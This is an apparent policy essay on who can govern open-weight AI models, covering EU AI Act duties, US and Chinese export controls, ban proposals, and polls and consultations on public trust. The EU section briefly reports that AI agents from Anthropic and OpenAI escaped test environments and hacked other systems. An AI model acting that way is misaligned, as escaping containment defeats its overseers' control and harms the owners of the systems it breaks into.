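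Developers may also be able to pass their duties on. Suppose a Beijing company supplies a model to a Californian one, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. Freshfields explains that the Beijing company generally counts as the model's provider, but if it has clearly excluded such use, the Californian company becomes the provider. The Commission could reach the Californian company more easily, but that company would know much less about how the model was made.

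The Commission isn't publicly known to have fined an open model's developer or restricted the model's access to the market. Its first big cases may concern closed systems. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk uses and left model providers' duties in place.

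Providers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer. The Commission's new powers matter most for companies like these, but it has not yet used them on any.

### What the United States decided before 2026

In a 2023 order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but it didn't rule them out later. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act if a model crossed one.

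The US government has collected a good deal of evidence about open models, mostly through CAISI's tests. It has not published thresholds that would trigger action, and there was no agreed response when Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network in July 2026.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted all published weights. The Commerce Department said the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the strongest open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

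The Trump administration dropped the rule within months, and in July 2025 its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. The formal repeal did not come until 19 November 2026, according to Hamamoto (2026), a consultant who advises Japanese companies on export rules.

### Two hosted models and an exemption

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

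The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considered it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Anthropic's foreign customers sent questions to a server and got answers back, without ever receiving the weights. The department imposed the controls because of the models' hacking abilities and later lifted them, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The models returned on 1 July.

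Customers who lost access could turn to open models. Within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which it marketed as a model that any company could run on its own hardware regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare argues that neither release was a coincidence, but developers can't build such models in a few days, so the order probably affected only the timing and marketing. The alternatives were good enough to attract customers. Fortune (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 about as capable as leading American models from February and March, at a much lower price.

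Two months later, the government took a very different approach to American open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described reports that new guidelines for reviewing frontier models exempted American companies' open models. The review is voluntary and was meant to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check how wide the exemption is.

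These two decisions are hard to reconcile because the government intervened against models that Anthropic could still withdraw but exempted open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. A government test of an open model would be most useful in the 30 days before release.

The exemption may do little harm for now. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trails the best Chinese one by about three months, and CAISI can test any published model without permission. The exemption would matter much more if an American company openly released a model close to the frontier, because the government might then learn what the model could do at the same time as everyone else.

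### Where export controls can still work

Export licensing requires a company to get the government's permission before it sends something to a foreigner. This assumes that the government can identify the exporter and that the foreigner can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Neither is true of public weights, which people can copy from one another without involving the developer. American export law also doesn't generally cover technology that is already public and can be passed on without restriction. A licence requirement for American companies doesn't stop Moonshot from publishing a model in Beijing.

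Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is before publication, when the developer has the only copy. A government could require a licence to release a model, although American rules have so far exempted open releases.

Governments can also restrict access to hardware. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, as Graham Webster, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, points out in Tech Policy Press. A government that controls the sale of chips or the rental of computing power can therefore limit large-scale use of a model even after its release. These controls won't help with small models, including those that people use on laptops to make fake nudes.

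American chip controls meant to hold China back may encourage Chinese start-ups to publish their model weights, the kind of release that Washington finds hardest to control. Webster says one reason these start-ups publish weights is that a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve customers while training their next models. The controls do seem to have slowed Chinese developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. An essay in Just Security is probably right that export controls can gain time but can't decide who leads once open models have spread.

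### The White House accord

The United States has also tried voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

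All of the six companies except Anthropic have released the weights of at least one model. Google has Gemma, Meta has Llama, Nvidia has Nemotron and OpenAI has gpt-oss, while SpaceX's AI division has published older versions of Grok. The six don't include Amazon, which makes Ergo, or any Chinese developer.

The audits could be valuable for open models if they cover how a company decides to publish weights, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model. But the commitments are voluntary, and the deadlines concern a company's internal controls. Neither gives the government or the auditor the power to stop a release.

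### Why Beijing has let the releases continue

China's government has more power over the leading open models than any other government, and it could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights by legal or other means. Webster argues that it hasn't done so partly because open releases benefit China. They have put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to China's cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff. And they undercut expensive American models, which may appeal to leaders who resent American chip controls.

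Free models also benefit China diplomatically. It has repeatedly promised to help developing countries build AI capabilities, in official plans that Cheung and Wang list, and free models are a cheap way to do so. An earlier USCC paper describes a commercial loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption.

Webster doubts that fear of dissent will change officials' minds. People in China have to pass several identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, the models have some political discipline built in, and the best ones need expensive hardware. A dissident who used one to organise a protest would still have to communicate through platforms that the state watches closely.

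Webster considers hacking a more plausible trigger, since people could use an open Chinese model against Chinese targets as well as foreign ones. But by August 2026 this risk evidently hadn't been enough. He bases these explanations on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts and presents them as hypotheses. Officials may have other, undisclosed reasons.

In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and in the same speech asked for greater awareness of risk and better safeguards against loss of control. Some observers took his call for open source as a firm commitment to open models. Webster reads the speech as evidence that the government hasn't settled how to balance the two aims, which fits what officials were doing at the time. The Wire China (2026) cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign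 access to their most advanced models, up to barring public release.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, website or app. The commerce ministry promised to simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne, and technology that is already public would remain outside the controls.

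The Chinese draft and the American order of June differ most in how they treat hosted services.

| Way of reaching foreign users | American order of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, for instance through an API | Licence required for two named models | Not covered |
| Deploying restricted technology abroad | Licence required for the same two models | Covered |
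| Publishing new weights | Didn't arise, as both models were closed | Simplified licensing |
| Weights that are already public | Didn't arise | Not covered |

The Chinese approach fits open-weight models better. The state has less need to intervene in advance with a hosted service, because the developer can cut it off if something goes wrong. A permission requirement for weights is useful only if it applies before release, because the developer cannot recall them afterward.

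Part of the system took effect on the day it was proposed, when exporters had to start registering certain transfers. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had won approval for global use of their models, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment.

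MiniMax's registration covers recent models and some unreleased ones, for both open publication and overseas licensing, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The founder of an AI start-up told the news service that smaller companies had previously held back from foreign business because they had to guess where the legal limits were. A clear procedure may make it easier for these companies to release models.

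Through the procedure, the government also learns about models before they are public, which no Western government can count on for open models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the proposed licensing of open-source releases as automatic. If so, licensing won't block many releases at first, but officials could later end automatic approval for some of them without building a new system.

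Governments seem most likely to start with hacking. China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Such technology will be hard to separate from ordinary coding models, because a model that is good at finding and fixing flaws in a program is usually also useful for attacking it. The controls could stop releases like GLM-5.3 if they are read strictly, but would stop very few if they are read loosely.

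### Whether the leading Chinese models will stay open

Several American analysts expect Chinese developers to stop releasing their strongest models openly. Two weeks before the draft controls, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, that these models were unlikely to remain free to download. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open models.

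Companies may also close models for commercial reasons. Before DeepSeek V4 was released, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that the state was unlikely to spend the billions needed to keep open development going. It predicted that some companies would still open models slightly behind the Chinese frontier. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) considered state support important to the models' success so far, but also found no guarantee that it would last.

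Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks open models bring China's Communist Party too many political advantages for it to drop them, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so.

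The evidence so far supports those who expect the releases to continue. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out after ChinaTalk's forecast, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after China's draft controls. But none of these models was ahead of the best closed American ones. If a Chinese company overtook them, its model would be worth more if kept secret and could do more damage if misused. The most likely outcome is probably that companies keep their best models on their own servers and publish slightly weaker ones. The draft controls would allow this, since they don't cover hosted access.

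A closure would affect new models but not the copies already in use. AI Singapore could keep running its version of Qwen for years but would need another base model for its successor. Thorbecke expects the start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models to suffer more than the Chinese industry. Neither these users nor their governments have a say in the decision.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

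Governments outside China have more power over services than over weights. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The companies had told the authority that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The DeepSeek app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores before the order.

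R1's weights stayed on Hugging Face under a permissive licence, so anyone in Italy could still download the model or use it through another company that ran it.

The order may still have done most of what the authority wanted. The authority was worried about Italians' personal data going to China, and people who run R1 on their own computers send DeepSeek nothing. The order would have been almost useless against a danger in the model itself, such as giving help with hacking. Closing the app, which DeepSeek could monitor, would still have left people able to run R1 on their own computers, where nobody could monitor it.

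### Proposals for a ban

A ban could apply to open models in general or only to those from China. A general ban on releasing very capable open models would need a law that let the government act before publication. The Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models could provide this power if it covered open ones. On its own, a general ban would achieve little at present, because the strongest American open model is weaker than several Chinese ones that are already public. Blocking it would barely reduce what an attacker could download, and would leave American companies that want an open model more dependent on China.

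Most recent American proposals are about Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, and might have treated anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights as an importer. The debate intensified after July 2026. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that Kimi K3 had compressed a year of unresolved argument into a single news cycle.

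Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) puts testing and standards ahead of restriction, which seems a better order than starting with a ban. It describes officials' alarm at a model that combined strong coding skills, public weights, low prices and few safeguards. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which would profit from the use of open models, dismissed the concerns and said excellent open models "should be used".

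The effect on users is a stronger objection. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models at about 90 percent of American models' capabilities for a lower price, and adds that companies can adapt them. A company that had to replace Qwen might pay more for a closed model it couldn't change, or use a weaker American open model.

Whether a ban would be worth its drawbacks depends on its purpose. If the worry is that Chinese models contain hidden flaws or reflect the Communist Party's views, keeping them out of sensitive American systems would help. The government can enforce that through contracts, as the House report recommends for federal work, because it can inspect contractors' records. But a ban on American use would do almost nothing to stop criminals from using Kimi K3 to break into American hospitals. The attackers may be abroad, and those at home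 are already breaking the law. A security company that obeyed the ban also couldn't use the model to find the hospitals' weaknesses first.

A narrow rule for sensitive uses therefore looks justified, ideally based on tests of each model and not only on its country of origin. A ban on private use would be very hard to enforce because the government would have to search people's computers for model files. Chae and colleagues' work on missing documentation also suggests that many companies wouldn't know whether a product contained a Chinese model.

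Only a government with authority over the developer can prevent a dangerous release, and for most of the leading open models that is the Chinese government. Other governments can influence how it uses that power only through negotiation. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments worry about AI-assisted hacking, so they could start by agreeing to warn each other before a company in either country publishes a model that is unusually good at hacking.

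## Whom the public and experts trust to lead

Governments can have the power to stop a release, but people may not trust them to use it well. Polls, public comments and expert meetings give some evidence of whom people would accept in each role. Most available polls are American and cover AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about open models.

### Who should test AI and write its rules

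Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit. The survey ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* on Longterm Wiki, a partly automated reference site. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while only 48 percent wanted the government to do it and 37 percent wanted each company to. Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, since the figures total more than 100 percent.

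Opinion on who should write the rules was more evenly divided. Fifty-four percent supported the US government writing them, 53 percent wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and only 16 percent would let each company write its own.

The preference for independent experts is a reason not to leave audits to developers. Its implications for CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are less clear, because their specialists work for governments and respondents might have counted them either as independent experts or as part of government.

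Three polls from 2026 covered similar topics. The polling company Verasight published one, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*. The other two come from groups that favour stronger regulation. The AI Policy Institute published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and The Hill described a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

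| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% in favour |
| Verasight | Same | Public disclosure of safety test results for those systems | 89% in favour |
| Verasight | Same | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June | Mandatory safety standards or a deregulatory approach | Majorities in both parties for mandatory standards |
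| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Republican voters, published 14 May | Mandatory tests, voluntary tests or none | 71%, 17% and 12% |

In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question named this tradeoff, which matters because people often agree with safety measures when a poll mentions no downside.

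The AI Policy Institute also found that 86 percent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Taken literally, this would rule out publishing the weights of these systems, since nobody could switch off every copy, but probably few respondents had open models in mind.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine its development. Their top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing AI came fourth. These top choices include a kind of body that has so far had little part in testing open models.

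Companies get more public support when a government wants to use AI in ways they forbid. In *调查:大多数美国人认为应该允许科技公司设定人工智能限制*, a survey by the American technology think tank ITIF, 67 percent of respondents said that companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even against the government's wishes. When the question included domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples, 53 percent would let AI companies impose such limits. These limits are much harder to enforce on an open model.

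### Wanting regulation without trusting the regulator

Many Americans want more regulation and doubt that their government can provide it. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet most Americans don't expect government policy to ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to a CBS News poll.

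This trust also depends on party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The most likely explanation is that people judge whoever is in office. If so, a regulator could lose half the public's confidence at an election without changing anything it does. An audit institute with some independence from ministers would be less exposed to this.

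Distrust of government hasn't made people more confident in business. Gallup found in a separate survey that Americans had become less positive about AI in 2026, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments to regulate AI more than people anywhere else do, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Some Southeast Asians use AI Singapore's version of Qwen, but their governments have no authority over Alibaba's decision to release the original model.

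### A poll about open models

In 2023, the AI Policy Institute had the polling company YouGov ask 1,128 people online whether "we" should open-source powerful AI models. Aaronson (2025) reports in *Talking to a Brick Wall* that 23 percent said yes, 47 percent said no and 30 percent didn't know.

The wording probably affected the answers. The question described open-source models as ones whose code is public, without mentioning weights. It then presented supporters' hope of spreading the benefits of AI beyond a few companies, followed by opponents' warning that bad actors could build biological weapons. A vivid danger placed last is likely to stay in people's minds. The poll also predates the Chinese models that now lead, and it covered whether to release models, not who should decide. It is weak evidence of opposition to open models, though the large share of undecided people is believable.

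### The 2024 consultation on open weights

Before the US Commerce Department recommended against restricting open weights in July 2024, its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, invited the public to comment. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports 362. Aaronson, a professor of international affairs, removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 comments by sender.

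| Sender | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutes | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

The consultation was less representative than its large share of individuals suggests. Most of those who identified themselves had a direct stake, for example as engineers, computer scientists or artists, and very few wrote only as consumers. Another 81 were anonymous. Only four individuals came from outside the United States. The NTIA asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most people answered one or two. Even the Open Technology Institute (2024), a policy group that works on such issues full time, mainly addressed parts of five of the nine main questions.

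Most commenters supported open models, and many of them also described risks. Aaronson didn't count whom they wanted in charge, because she was studying how the NTIA ran the consultation. Individual submissions at least show a range of views:

- Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) would leave the choice between open and closed to developers and their customers. It wanted policymakers to work with industry on standard ways to evaluate AI.
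- Engine, which speaks for start-ups, wanted rules to depend on how people use AI, whether the model is open or closed.
- The Consumer Technology Association accepted that there might be new rules but wanted them to be flexible and based on risk.
- OpenAI supported both kinds of release. It added that keeping some models closed had let it fix problems it discovered later.
- The Open Source Initiative pointed to its own process for defining open-source AI.

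Companies and trade groups generally favoured arrangements that would leave them or their members free to act. They may still be right, but the comments shouldn't be counted as votes.

Aaronson also found little sign that the comments had influenced the NTIA. Its final report barely referred to them, and the agency cancelled an interview in which she had hoped to ask why. Public Knowledge, which had submitted a comment, praised the report as informed by a "diversity of stakeholders" from industry, academia and civil society. The group also agreed with the report's conclusions, which may have led it to view the process more favourably. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a consultation can hear from many kinds of organisation and still miss most of the public.

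### What comments can achieve

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but supplied less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. Citations don't measure quality, though, and Tran and colleagues couldn't tell whether officials used them.

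Individuals cited the least, and they wrote most of the 10,452 comments that Tran and colleagues excluded because they were under two pages. A short account of being harmed by a fake nude might contain no citations, but an official might still learn something from it that isn't in a long legal brief.

Public comments have some effect on binding rules. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on American regulations, found that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11 to 26 percent of the time. The NTIA was preparing advice for the president, not a binding rule, so commenters had no draft provisions to amend.

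### The Columbia Convening

Expert opinion on open models is easier to find in meetings than in surveys. A meeting can show what a group of experts agreed on, but not how many others share their view.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes one such meeting, which Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Twelve people spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper, and then more than 45 experts and practitioners met to match known harms with technical remedies and find the gaps. The resulting research agenda informed parts of the French government's AI summit in February 2025.

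The participants came from companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face, as well as universities, non-profits and Taiwan's digital ministry. Kapoor, Srikumar and Hawkins all took part, so the results aren't independent of their own proposals and studies. None of the 20 named authors is from OpenAI, Anthropic or a Chinese developer.

The hosts had also favoured openness from the start. They began the series in 2023 with an open letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. It isn't surprising that a meeting they organised and paid for concluded that openness can make AI safer.

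François and colleagues mostly address the companies that build products on open models. They ask these companies to check safety filters for mistakes and bias, and to involve outsiders in deciding what risk is acceptable for a particular use. They want filter makers to cover more languages and let users adjust the settings. Volunteers could help platforms vet reports of incidents involving open models, and public institutions should contribute data that makes models less biased. Affected communities could help test models and write the policies for reporting harm, as long as this doesn't turn into unpaid labour.

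These requests would make open models safer to use, but they don't settle who should lead. François and colleagues call accountability a critical part of the discussion but leave it outside their scope. They also concentrate on accidents and misuse by people with little skill, so their agenda offers less protection against a capable attacker who removes the filters.

### What industry wants from lawmakers

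Organised interests have been much more specific about what they don't want. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups asked American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and OpenAI, although OpenAI has also called for more scrutiny of open models. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

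The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, made a similar appeal in December. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports its argument that companies across many industries benefit from open models, partly through lower costs. Many software companies build on such models, so they are well placed to know this, but they are less likely to notice harm to people who never buy their products.

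The appeal came a month after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about hacking would have given the same answer, so the result gives lawmakers a reason to act on AI but little guidance on open models.

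### Who doesn't turn up

People are more likely to take the time to respond to a consultation if they have a lot to gain or lose. A company that saves millions by using Qwen can pay someone to answer the NTIA's questions. Someone who might one day be defrauded with a modified model has only a small chance of a large loss, and so has little reason to read a notice in the Federal Register. Aaronson makes a similar point, citing the economist Mancur Olson's argument that citizens reserve their limited time for a few issues they care about deeply.

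People who have already been harmed face other obstacles. A woman whose classmate made a fake nude of her probably doesn't know which model he used, or that it was open. If she does comment, she may have to choose between describing publicly what happened under her name and staying anonymous, and officials would find an anonymous account harder to check.

Users in poorer countries may depend on open models because closed ones cost too much, but an American consultation isn't designed to reach them. Existing safety tools also protect them less. Most of the filters that François and colleagues compared worked only in English, so a company in Kenya that builds a Swahili service on an open model may have to make its own filters. Either a careless release or a ban could hurt these users, and the industry letter and the American polls don't show which they fear more.

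AI could widen the gap if people use it to write their comments. *DOCKET* compared language models' comments on proposed rules with those real people had written. The models mostly repeated points made by government and industry commenters, and rarely those made by trade unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't correct this.

A better method is to choose the participants instead of waiting for volunteers. In 2022, Meta and Stanford University recruited nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries to spend a weekend discussing online bullying, with experts to answer questions. They gave the same questionnaires to a similar group that hadn't taken part, to see whether the discussion changed people's minds. A government or foundation could run the same exercise on open models, with places reserved for users in countries that import them and for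 people harmed by modified versions. It should ask participants who ought to test these models and who should be able to stop a release. An independent organiser would be preferable to a company that publishes open models.
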